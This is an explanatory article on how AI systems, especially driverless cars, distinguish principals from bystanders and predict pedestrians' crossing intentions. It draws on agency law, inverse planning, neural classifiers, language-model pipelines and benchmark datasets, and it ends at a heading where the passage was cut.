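# How AI Systems Infer and Respect the Intentions of Bystanders

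## Who is a bystander, and why must an AI system guess what they want?

Many AI systems now take actions, such as driving cars, moving robots through buildings, booking rooms and sending emails. Each system acts for somebody, usually the person who switched it on or the company that runs it, but it also affects people who never gave it an instruction. Research on how these systems should treat those people spans traffic engineering, robotics, law, philosophy and machine learning. Much of the evidence comes from driverless cars, because they have the longest record.

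A driverless car is carrying a passenger through a city at 30 miles per hour. Ahead, a woman stands at the kerb, facing the road. The passenger has given the car a destination, but the woman hasn't told it anything. She may be about to cross, waiting for the car to pass, or looking for a friend on the other side. The car covers about 13 metres every second, so it has to choose what to do before her plans are obvious. Braking for everyone who stands near a road would hold up the passenger and the traffic behind him, but braking only for people already in the road would sometimes be too late. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, point out that needless hesitation also raises the risk of an accident.

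### Principals, bystanders and counterparties

The passenger is a *principal*, a person or organisation whose instructions the AI system should follow. The company that operates the car is another. The woman is a *bystander*, a person who is affected by the system's actions but has no authority to instruct it. A *counterparty* is a person the system deals with directly on its principal's behalf, such as a seller it bargains with.

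A person with no authority over an AI system can still have interests that the system should consider. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should weigh from the people whose interests it should weigh. In a negotiation, for instance, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

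A single request can involve all three roles. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how assistants trust their users, lists everyday requests that affect a person the assistant knows only from the user's account. One is a letter to a landlord complaining about a neighbour. The user is the principal, and the landlord is a counterparty if the assistant sends the letter itself. The neighbour is a bystander, and may never learn that software was involved.

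People also change roles quickly. When a passenger gets out of the stopped car and walks round the bonnet, he becomes a pedestrian. He no longer has a say over the car, which now has to guess where he is going. A woman at the kerb who looks like a bystander may be a principal because she ordered the car, though nothing in her posture shows it. Anthropic has a similar problem distinguishing users from operators (businesses or developers that build on its models), and it classifies them by their role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are. The same rule works for classifying the people around a car.

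### Three parties in law, two in computer science

Agency law has long dealt with people who act for other people. In the standard American statement of the rules, an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent owes the principal loyalty. Where the instructions don't cover something, the agent may do what it reasonably understands the job to require. Anyone the agent deals with while doing the job is a *third party*, and the rules about third parties mostly concern information. If a seller makes a deal with an agent acting within its authority and knows who the principal is, the seller has a contract with that principal. If the agent conceals that any principal exists, the seller can hold the agent to the deal.

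Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have focused on the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective, and neglected third parties. In their view, the usual training of language models to be helpful, honest and harmless also centres on the provider and the user. That did little damage while a model only produced text for the person reading it, but a model that can act can affect other people too. Their example is a bot that books restaurant tables and resells them. The honesty that developers train into models does not yet include telling the restaurant whom the bot works for, and the restaurant bears the loss when nobody turns up.

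Later work gives Riedl and Desai some support. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* and note that standard chat formats still put human input into a single "user" role. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) addresses Riedl and Desai's point directly. It found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected rarely got notice or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

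Still, the charge fits the textbook theory better than it fits the whole discipline. Engineers have been building pedestrian forecasts for driverless cars for years. Philosophers of AI have also considered more parties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a framework by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that includes four: the AI system, the user, the developer and society, though "society" is too broad a category to single out an individual bystander. In a longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl acknowledge that other parts of computer science do protect third parties in online trade, such as the systems that authenticate buyers and guarantee payment.

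A bigger limit of the argument for present purposes is that Riedl and Desai's third party is nearly always a seller, and so a counterparty rather than a bystander. A seller can ask who is paying, demand a card number or refuse the deal. The woman at the kerb can do none of this, and learning who owns the car would not help her across the road. When Riedl and Desai discuss driverless cars, they treat the person outside as part of the problem of specifying the car's objective, such as what it should do if avoiding one collision means hitting a person or a building.

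Negligence law is more useful for people who have no deal to refuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the rule from Donoghue, a British case of 1932: a person must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that could foreseeably injure their "neighbours", meaning those whom their actions closely affect. A pedestrian in front of a car is the driver's neighbour, even if the two have never met or made a contract. The rule is harder to apply to software agents. The same paper notes that negligence depends on what someone could foresee, and that a user who hands over a task may not foresee the hundreds of decisions the agent then makes.

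### What she will do, intends, prefers and has a right to

"What does she want?" covers at least four separate questions, and a system can answer one correctly while getting the others wrong.

Ashayer and colleagues distinguish a pedestrian's crossing *intention*, which is her internal decision to cross, from a crossing *prediction*, which is a forecast of whether she will be in the road. Philosophers have examined the same distinction. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, a commentary on Elizabeth Anscombe's book about intention, uses the example "I am going to fail this exam". The sentence is a forecast if a nervous student says it, but it announces an intention if the student plans to hand in a blank page, so its grammar doesn't show which is meant.

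A *preference* is what a person would like best, whether or not she has decided to pursue it. An *entitlement* is what other people owe her, regardless of what she prefers.

With a small change to the kerb scene, all four differ. Suppose the woman is at a marked crossing where the local rule gives waiting pedestrians priority. She would prefer to stay on her own side of the street, but roadworks have closed the pavement ahead, so she intends to let the car go by and then cross. The car then slows for a bend, and she takes this as an invitation and steps out. She would prefer not to cross at all, she intended until that moment to cross after the car, she will actually cross before it, and she is entitled to have the car stop and let her choose.

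If a car had perfect information about what a pedestrian was thinking as she stood there, but didn't predict what she would do next, it would drive into her path. Predicting her movements perfectly would prevent a collision, but the car could still wrong her. If drivers on this street never give way, and she has learned never to step out in front of them, the prediction that she will not cross is right every day. A car that acts only on that prediction will never give her the right of way she is owed.

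Designers have more information about what a user wants than about what a bystander wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those that show in behaviour), ideal preferences, interests or values. A bystander gives no instructions, and a system has to infer their intentions and revealed preferences from a few seconds of watching, which tells it very little about their ideal preferences, interests or values. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that a rule of following human intentions is incomplete guidance where there are multiple parties, and treats alignment instead as the fair treatment of people's claims. This approach puts more emphasis on what others owe a bystander than on what the bystander intends. A system can often know what a bystander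 is owed without inferring their intentions, because some entitlements, such as those at a pedestrian crossing, are the same for everyone.

### Why a bystander is harder to read than a user

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can look at the request and the conversation so far, or ask. Anthropic tells Claude to look for the user's immediate desires, deeper goals and unstated standards, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. An AI system trying to work out what the woman at the kerb wants has only her posture, her position and perhaps a glance.

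A pedestrian also gives the car no feedback. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how developers learn from the moments when a human driver takes over and corrects the system, but a pedestrian has no controls to take over. The car's cameras do record whether she crossed, which is useful for checking forecasts. If she stayed on the kerb, though, the recording does not show whether she was content to wait or felt that the car had kept her from crossing.

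Under the rules that Desai and Riedl cite, a principal can assess the agent's performance, instruct it and dismiss it, but a bystander can do none of these. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes bystanders "who never consented to being affected", and uses the term *bystander disempowerment* for the loss of control that an assistant serving someone else can cause them.

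An AI system may also have much less time with a bystander than with its user. An assistant may have months of history with its user, while the car may have a second or two with the woman, or less if she walks out from behind a parked van. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, as saying of an object that appears from behind a parked car, "Milliseconds really matter".

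The most awkward difficulty is that the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the car's. Ashayer and colleagues include combinations such as "hesitating while vehicle slows" among their model's features, because neither half means much alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that she steps out if the car holds its speed and a 70% chance if it slows. The probability that she will cross then depends on what the car does next, but the car needs that probability to decide what to do. A user can react to an assistant as well, but usually has time to read the answer and object.

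The pedestrian at the kerb is in one respect an easy case, because she can do only a few things in the next three seconds and the car's sensors can detect her. The neighbour in the landlord's letter might want anything, and the assistant knows about him only from the person complaining.

### How a driverless car perceives, predicts and plans

The car in the scene is a *Level 4* vehicle. The term comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). According to *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 4 system is fully responsible for the driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver. Engineers call the limits on where and when it may drive, such as one neighbourhood in good weather,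 its operational design domain.

Nebot and Berrio Perez class the robotaxi service that Waymo opened in Austin, Texas, in 2025 as Level 4, which means nobody on board has to watch the road or take over when necessary. They contrast it with the supervised system that Tesla sells to drivers, which can handle a whole trip but requires a person to do both. That person may notice the woman if the software does not.

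The classical design divides driving into steps, which the software repeats many times a second. In the first step, *perception*, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed a module that picks out objects and estimates where they are and how fast they are moving. Its output might be "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, at the kerb, standing still". A map and a location estimate place the car in the same scene. *Prediction* then forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. For the woman, it might produce one path that stays on the pavement and another that enters the road, with a probability for each. In the *planning* step, the *planner* uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed. A control layer converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

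Dividing the work this way makes faults easier to find, but a mistake in one step carries into the next. The planner cannot give way to a woman whom perception has missed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the parts can also fit together badly, because perception may score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning, and prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Developers have responded with *end-to-end* systems, in which they train all the steps together to improve the final driving. Tesla went furthest with its version 12, released in 2024, which replaced the whole chain from camera to controls with a single neural network.

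Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training a driving model in two rounds. In the first, the model learns to copy good human drivers, and picks up their unwritten conventions about merging and yielding along with some of their biases. In the second, developers reward it for larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions by a human. How the car treats a person at the kerb will therefore depend a good deal on how the drivers in its training data treated people in the same position.

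Few designs are purely one kind or the other. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that is trained end to end but still has recognisable parts. One component quickly fuses the sensor readings into objects. Another, a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and answers in text), handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo's engineers can therefore look up what the system expected the woman to do. In a single network that runs from camera to brake, that expectation may exist only as a pattern spread across the network's internal numbers, and anyone investigating a collision would have to extract it.

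## How does a driverless car work out what a pedestrian intends?

The car estimates the probability that a pedestrian will enter the road from a record of where they have been over the last few seconds, and perhaps of how they are standing and where they are looking. The oldest methods extrapolate the pedestrian's movement without inferring what they are trying to do. Later methods infer a goal from the movement or learn from recordings of other pedestrians, and researchers have recently begun to use language models.

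### Carrying her movement forward

The simplest forecast is that a pedestrian will keep moving at her current speed and in her current direction. In a *constant-velocity model*, the software measures her movement between the last two observations and repeats it for every future step. If her position is p and her velocity is v, the forecast for t seconds from now is p + vt. If she is two metres from the kerb and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the model predicts that she will reach it in about 1.4 seconds.

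For people who are already walking, it is surprisingly hard to beat the assumption that they will keep the same speed and direction. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested this constant velocity method against the neural networks of the time on footage from university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each method used 3.2 seconds of a person's movement to forecast the next 4.8. Constant velocity missed by 0.39 metres on average, and the best network that also gave a single path missed by 0.44. One reason was that the networks had learned the usual walking directions of the places in their training footage, which didn't fit a new place. Engineers still use the method. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a paper on robots that move among people,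 applies it to everyone walking in a straight line.

The constant-velocity formula works much less well for the woman standing at the kerb. Her velocity is zero, so the formula predicts that she will stay there indefinitely and gives no warning until she moves. The worst forecast that Schöller and colleagues picked out in their example scene was for a person who suddenly turned sharply, and they doubt that anyone could have predicted the turn from the person's earlier track.

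The constant-velocity method also predicts destinations poorly, even where it predicts positions well. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) compared it with a model that includes decision points along a route. That model's forecasts included the place where the person ended up 95% of the time, against 39% for constant velocity.

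### Social forces

In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), the physicists Helbing and Molnár proposed describing a pedestrian as if forces were pushing and pulling her. These forces represent her motivation to speed up, slow down or turn.

The first force pulls her towards her destination. It equals her desired velocity minus her current velocity, divided by a reaction time, which Helbing and Molnár set at half a second. Someone at rest who wants to walk at 1.34 metres per second, the average they used, would at first accelerate at about 2.7 metres per second squared. Other forces push her away from strangers and from borders such as walls and street edges, and grow as she gets closer. Friends and shop windows can attract her. The model adds these forces and some random variation to get the change in her velocity.

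These simple rules reproduce some behaviors of real crowds. In the simulations, people walking in the same direction formed lanes, and two groups meeting at a narrow door took turns going through, although none of the rules covered lanes or turns.

The first force needs a destination, but the car has to find out which side of the road the woman is heading for. Helbing and Molnár supply the destination as an input. They treat choosing one as a different kind of behaviour, to be modelled with decision theory, and confine their own model to more or less automatic reactions. If an engineer enters a destination across the road, the model describes how the woman gets there. She stays on the pavement if the destination is on her own side, because the edge of the street repels her.

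Zhang and Berger (2023) reviewed 92 papers in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods for Urban Scenarios* and concluded that too many things influence pedestrians' behavior for models based on constant velocity or social forces to predict it accurately.

### Reasoning back from action to goal

*Inverse planning* infers a person's goal from their actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed it in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) as a theory of how people understand one another. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that reach it efficiently. An observer can do the reverse and ask which goal would make the observed actions a sensible choice. In their opening example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, finished one errand and set off on the next, or be behaving erratically.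 The observer can judge each explanation by how likely it makes her turn and how common it is in general.

The method assumes that people act roughly sensibly towards their goals. In symbols:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × ∏ₜ [ exp(β·Q(aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(β·Q(a)) ]

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen her act. Q(a) is the value of an action for that goal, starting from where she is now. It is usually the total penalty for reaching the goal if she begins with that action, with a minus sign, so that routes with smaller penalties have higher values. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the penalty was 1 for a step to the next square and √2 for a diagonal step. Standing still also had a penalty of 1, because a person with a goal wants to reach it without delay. The exponential turns each value into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over all the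 available actions turns those numbers into probabilities. The symbol ∏ means that the software multiplies the probabilities of all the actions it has seen. It does this for every goal and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The number β (beta) sets how closely a pedestrian's actions are expected to follow the best plan for her goal. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) explains β by describing its two extremes. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever she wants, so watching her reveals nothing about her goal. As β approaches infinity, she almost always takes the best action for her goal.

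An invented example shows how much the inference depends on β. The woman is standing a pace back from the kerb and can step towards it, stay where she is or walk on along the pavement. If she wants to cross, stepping towards the kerb scores 1.1 units better than either alternative. If she is going to a shop on her own side, walking on scores better than the other two by the same amount. With β = 1, the formula gives the step towards the kerb a probability of 0.6 if she wants to cross and 0.2 if she wants the shop. With β = 3, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.03, so a single step is nearly conclusive evidence that she wants to cross.

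A system can also estimate β as it observes a person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a small quadcopter flying near a person on foot. The software predicted that she would walk straight to a known spot, and it used β to represent the robot's confidence in that prediction rather than how rational she was. It assigned a probability to each of about ten values of β and updated these probabilities after every movement she made. In one scenario she walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. Her detour was an unlikely route to the expected spot, so the estimate of β fell and the forecast spread over more of the room. This would be useful in a car, because the forecast becomes less certain when a pedestrian moves in ways the model doesn't explain. However, the method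 assumes that the person does not react to the robot, and a pedestrian at a kerb is usually watching the car.

The formula has another weakness on a road, because Baker and colleagues assumed that the person can see everything relevant around her. Suppose the woman is looking at her phone and hasn't noticed the car. The formula heavily penalizes stepping in front of a moving car, so it will rate that step as very unlikely, even though she is quite likely to take it. A fuller model would also have to infer what she has seen, and Baker and colleagues only sketch one.

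β doesn't repair this, because it allows only for random lapses. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which applies the same formula to situations described in words, acknowledges that it covers deviations from the best plan only if they are not systematic. A child who regularly thinks that cars are slower than they are is making the same mistake each time.

The software has to work out a plan for each goal on its list of candidates, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) shows that the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of goals. For vehicles the list is short. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses inverse planning to infer where other cars are going, and takes its candidates mostly from the road layout, using the visible end of the current road and the roads that connect to it. Pavements constrain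 people much less. An engineer can reduce the woman's options to "crossing" and "not crossing", but "not crossing" covers waiting for a bus, hailing a taxi and looking for a friend, and people move differently when they do each of these.

### The woman at the kerb, in numbers

With only two possibilities, the calculation can be done by hand using Bayes' rule, of which the inverse planning formula is a special case. All the numbers are invented. Suppose 30% of the people who stand where she is standing cross in front of the next car. She steps towards the kerb, which has a probability of 0.6 if she is crossing and 0.2 if she isn't, as in the example with β = 1. Then she glances at the car, which has a probability of 0.7 if she is about to cross and 0.4 if she isn't.

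| | Crossing | Not crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Step towards the kerb | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Glance at the car | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Product of the three | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| Share of the total (0.182) | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The car's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the different things she may intend. The probability that she intends to cross has risen from 30% to about 69%. The car can also update its belief one cue at a time. The step alone raises that probability to 56%, which then becomes the prior for the glance. If the engineer had set β at 3, the step alone would have raised it to 92%.

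Unlike the step, the glance doesn't take her any closer to either side of the road, so a plan based on walking distance gives it no value. An engineer would have to get the 0.7 and the 0.4 by counting how often people in recordings looked at the car.

Multiplying the cues also assumes that they are independent given her intention. Among people who are going to cross, those who step forward must be just as likely to look as those who don't, and the same must hold among people who aren't going to cross. This is doubtful, because anyone who moves closer to traffic has a reason to check it. Suppose that, among people who have just stepped towards the kerb, 90% of those who are crossing look at the car, and so do 80% of those who aren't. The overall rates can still be 0.7 and 0.4, but a glance after a step is only weak evidence that she will cross, and the probability falls from 69% to 59%.

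Dependence between the two cues can also make them stronger evidence together than the simple product suggests. If people who step forward for some other reason, such as to look for a bus, glance at the approaching car only 30% of the time, the probability that a pedestrian who does both intends to cross is 79%.

The worst version of this mistake is counting the same evidence repeatedly. A glance that lasts a third of a second appears in ten frames of ordinary video. If the software treated those frames as ten independent glances, its estimated probability that the pedestrian was crossing would rise to 99.7%.

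Intentions also change, and simple multiplication handles this badly. If a woman waits for some time, each moment is a little more evidence that she isn't going to cross, and the probability of crossing may fall so low that one step towards the road barely raises it. *Flash* (2022), a prediction system for driving, deals with this by "forgetting". After each update, it mixes in a small amount of a belief that treats all goals as equally likely. If that belief has a weight of 10%, the woman's 69% becomes 67%, and however long she waits, the probability that she will cross never drops below 5%.

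### Classifiers that learn from video

Most researchers now train a neural network on recordings of pedestrians, each labelled with whether the person crossed, instead of choosing these probabilities by hand. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers don't have to specify how strongly a glance suggests that someone will cross, or how much that evidence overlaps with the evidence from a step, because the network can learn both from the examples. However, it can only learn from the kinds of street and person in the recordings.

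These models are usually called *intention* classifiers. Zhang and Berger note that many studies use "intention" to mean what the pedestrian then did, because intentions are hard to label. A network trained on those labels predicts crossing rather than intention. Some studies have instead asked several people to watch each clip and judge whether the pedestrian wants to cross, then averaged their answers.

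In several recent designs, a neural network receives about half a second of video, or 16 frames, and estimates whether the pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 to 27 metres in that time.

Li and Müller (2025), in *ACIT*, give their network six inputs in three pairs:

- A map of the whole scene that labels road, vehicles and other features, with the *optical flow* of the scene (the direction and speed at which each part of the image is moving).
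- A cropped image of the pedestrian, with the optical flow inside the crop.
- The car's own speed, with the position and size of the box around the pedestrian in the image.

Pairing the inputs helps the network interpret movement. If the car is turning, a woman standing still slides across the camera image, and the network needs data on the car's motion to distinguish this from walking. Within each pair, a mechanism called *attention* uses the content of one input to compute how much weight to give each part of the other. For example, movement near the woman's legs could increase the weight given to that part of her picture.

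Li and Müller's main change is to the order in which the network combines information. Many earlier designs summarised each input over the whole half-second, then combined the summaries. Those summaries might record that the pedestrian lifted her head and that the car slowed down, but not that both happened at the same moment. ACIT combines the inputs at each frame before combining information across frames. The learned weighting seems to help, since accuracy fell by 4 and 3 percentage points on the two versions of the test set when Li and Müller replaced it with simple addition across the three pairs.

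*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar network called ADAPT. It replaces optical flow with estimates of depth and adds *body pose*, the positions of 17 points on the body, such as joints. A change in pose can show that a pedestrian is shifting her weight before the box around her has moved. ADAPT also adjusts, for each pedestrian, how much it relies on the close-up view and the wider scene. Rahman and colleagues argue that connecting every input to every other adds noise, so their network keeps only the strongest connections. ADAPT takes about 17 milliseconds to process a pedestrian, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour moves less than a quarter of a metre.

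Both networks classify one pedestrian at a time, but people at a kerb influence one another. *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels everyone in the scene together. It gives each possible set of labels a score, called its energy, and searches for the set with the lowest energy. The energy combines terms for each person's appearance and movement, for pairs of pedestrians, and for the surroundings, including the car's speed. Head direction helps determine which pedestrians to pair, because people who face the same way often cross together.

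An invented example shows how considering two people together can change a forecast. Judged separately, a woman has a 60% chance of crossing and the man beside her has a 20% chance. The method gives each label a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of its probability, then picks the pair of labels with the lowest total. If the two are strangers, it picks "she crosses, he stays", which totals 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.73. Now suppose the network has learned to add 0.5 when two people who seem to be together get different labels. That total rises to 1.23, while "both stay" totals 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.14, so the method now predicts that she will wait. This is sensible for most couples, but it is a dangerous error if she runs for the bus while he stays behind.

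The car also influences what the pedestrian does. *Understanding Interaction as You Need* (Yu, Yu and Qiu, 2026) first estimates where the pedestrian would go if nobody else were there. It then compares that estimate with the car's expected movement, estimates whether the pedestrian and the car repel or attract each other, and revises the first estimate. It repeats these steps several times to produce a single crossing probability, which researchers usually convert to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. A single probability can't give the car's planner separate forecasts of what the pedestrian will do if the car brakes and if it holds its speed.

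Ashayer and colleagues use a small network, with one to two million adjustable numbers, that works from structured features instead of video. The features fall into four groups: the pedestrian's attention, her position, the traffic situation, and combinations of these. The network also measures how far a case lies from the examples in its training data, so that the car can treat unfamiliar cases more cautiously. Many of the features are cues a human driver would mention, such as gaze, hesitation and commitment. Ashayer and colleagues extracted these cues from descriptions that people had written after watching the videos, not directly from the camera images. A car on the road would need another component to write such descriptions.

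### Describing the scene to a language model

In *VLM-VPI* (April 2026), Pu, Xie and Liu use a vision-language model to describe the pedestrian, then ask a second model to reason about what she will do. They argue that the usual methods look for patterns in movement, whereas a decision to cross depends on social cues and can change before the pedestrian's movement shows it.

When the car is at a junction and a pedestrian is less than 15 metres from its bumper, the system takes one image from the front camera. Qwen3-VL 8B, an openly available vision-language model, writes a short description of where the pedestrian is, which way her body and eyes seem to point, whether anything is distracting her and roughly how old she is. A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, then receives this description but not the image. It also receives a log of the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, recorded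 20 times a second, and six worked examples from real streets in Toronto. The examples show a child, an adult and an older person, each once letting the car pass and once not.

The language model must answer in a fixed format. It analyses the visual description, then the movement log, decides whether the pedestrian is "yielding" (letting the car go first) or "non-yielding", and gives a reason. If the answer is "non-yielding", a separate set of fixed rules brakes the car, starting further away from children and older people. If the answer is "yielding", the simulator's ordinary autopilot keeps driving.

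Pu and colleagues tested the system mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator. It classified 92.3% of 112 simulated encounters correctly, compared with 88.4% without the six examples and 78.4% for a simple rule based on distance and speed. It mistook 5.9% of non-yielding pedestrians for yielding ones, which is the more dangerous error. In a separate set of 200 encounters, the car and the pedestrian came within two seconds of colliding in 33, compared with 124 under the simple rule.

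The results are less impressive in the 14 most ambiguous encounters, where the words ought to help most. In these encounters, which involved false starts and changes of direction, the system was right 10 times, compared with 7 for a version that used only the image description and 8 for one that used only the movement log. A single image cannot show hesitation, which happens over time, and movement was a slightly better guide.

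Pu and colleagues also report that the system beat three classifiers trained on movement data, the best of which scored 82.4%. The comparison is weak because they trained the classifiers on just 78 simulated encounters and tested them on the remaining 34, whereas the language model's score covers all 112. The simulated pedestrians also follow the simulator's standard walking program, so their "intentions" are whatever the program makes them do next.

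No physical car has driven with the system. Its closest equivalent to a road test used 24 recorded clips of real pedestrians in Toronto, of which it classified 21 correctly. It misclassified 2 of the 12 people who did not yield. The system was much less accurate under occlusion, when another object hides part of a person from the sensors. It classified 17 of 18 clips correctly when most of the body was visible, but only 4 of 6 when more than 15% was hidden. Six clips are too few to establish a rate, but a drop makes sense because the second model works only from the first model's description.

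One of the main attractions of the approach is that the system writes out its reasons, so an investigator could read why it expected the woman to wait. Pu and colleagues support this with six example cases. In one, the description mistakenly has a child walking at a "calm pace" when the movement log shows the child crossing in front of the car. The second model reached the right answer by relying on the log. Six cases don't establish whether that model's stated reasons generally match what produced its decisions.

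Timing may be the bigger obstacle. The system queries the language model only once per encounter. If the woman changes her mind after being judged "yielding", the model does not reassess her, and the autopilot handles any braking. In further simulated encounters, the system missed six children and older people. Pu and colleagues attribute these errors to pedestrians who stood still and then set off within 0.3 seconds.

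The first verdict also has to arrive quickly. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds. In that time, one model has to write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other up to 500. Pu and colleagues don't report how long this takes. Their simulator advanced only when the controlling program told it to, so the car may not have moved at all while the models were producing an answer.

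## How good are these predictions, and for whom do they fail?

Researchers test most pedestrian-crossing classifiers on the same few dashcam datasets. On PIE, the larger of the two standard ones, recent networks predict about 90% of cases correctly one to two seconds ahead, but a program that always answered "not crossing" would get about 72% right, because most people near a road don't step out in front of the next car. Scores drop for predictions further ahead, and some networks do no better than guessing on footage from other cities.

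### What people did, and what observers thought they wanted

Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Are They Going to Cross?*, presented JAAD, a dataset of 346 short clips from North America and Europe. It adds labels for behaviour and surroundings to the usual boxes around pedestrians. For prediction, researchers use its record of whether each person crossed. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes the two versions they use. The behaviour version is skewed towards people who are crossing or about to cross. The full version adds 2,100 people who are visible but away from the road and not crossing, most of whom are easy to predict.

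*PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) also has labels for intention. These record observers' judgments, since learning for certain what the pedestrians wanted would have meant stopping them on the street to ask. The researchers filmed six hours of daytime driving in downtown Toronto and cut a clip of about three seconds for each of 1,842 pedestrians, ending before the moment when the person might cross. Five people in a laboratory and ten online workers per clip then answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale.

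On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the laboratory group reached 0.97 and the online workers 0.93. These figures are for the averaged answers of five people in the laboratory and ten online. For a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.57 online, so one stranger's opinion of what a pedestrian wants is much less dependable than the average. The hardest pedestrians to judge were those distracted by a phone or a companion at the kerb, and those near a bus stop.

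Wanting to cross was a poor predictor of crossing. Observers thought that 1,410 of the 1,842 pedestrians in PIE wanted to cross, but only 512 of those crossed in front of the car. A car that predicted that everyone who seemed to want to cross would do so would be wrong about the other 898, nearly half the people in PIE. Only two people crossed without observers thinking they wanted to. The labels don't show how many of the 898 were content to wait and how many would have crossed if the driver had let them.

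A correct forecast that a pedestrian will cross doesn't show whether they are at risk, because a person can cross a road without entering the car's path. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) therefore treats risk as a separate question from intention and action.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PSI*, narrowed the question to whether the person intends to cross in front of this car before it arrives. They randomly chose 196 encounters from more than 3,000 where the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction. The footage came from 110 ordinary drivers who recorded their trips for a year. Between 9 and 24 people, all with US driving licences, watched each 15-second video and marked, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian's intention was "cross", "not cross" or "not sure". They had to explain each change of answer.

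### How far 24 raters disagree

Raters largely agreed in most PSI scenes. Jing and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of raters who did not choose the most popular answer, and it averaged below 20% in 58% of the scenes. But in more than 30% of the scenes, there were moments when fewer than half the raters chose even the most popular answer, and these moments matter most because the car has to decide what to do during them.

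*When Do They Cross?* (2025) used the judgements of 24 PSI raters to measure how far intention precedes action. It counted "cross" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "not cross" as 0, averaged the answers in every frame, and took an average above 0.67 to mean that the intention to cross had become clear. This average can't distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who disagree with each other. It is 0.625 if 10 raters choose "cross", 10 "not sure" and 4 "not cross", and also if 15 choose "cross" and 9 "not cross".

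The study sorted 111 cases into five patterns of movement. When a pedestrian walked steadily into the road, the raters could tell that the person would cross about 1.0 seconds before the crossing began (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.95 seconds). The lead was also about a second for people who sped up as they crossed. In the other three patterns, which included hesitating and slowing down, the raters on average decided only after the person's body had moved, though the confidence intervals included zero. The differences between the five patterns were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.14).

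The raters had that useful second of warning only for people who were already walking, but a warning matters most for the woman standing at the kerb. The study had few cases of people truly standing still and then setting off, because most people who seem to stand keep shifting about. It also found that people who slowed down and let the car pass and people who sped up to cross first both looked at the car for longer than people who walked steadily across, so a long look alone doesn't show which they will do.

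### What a score of 90% is worth

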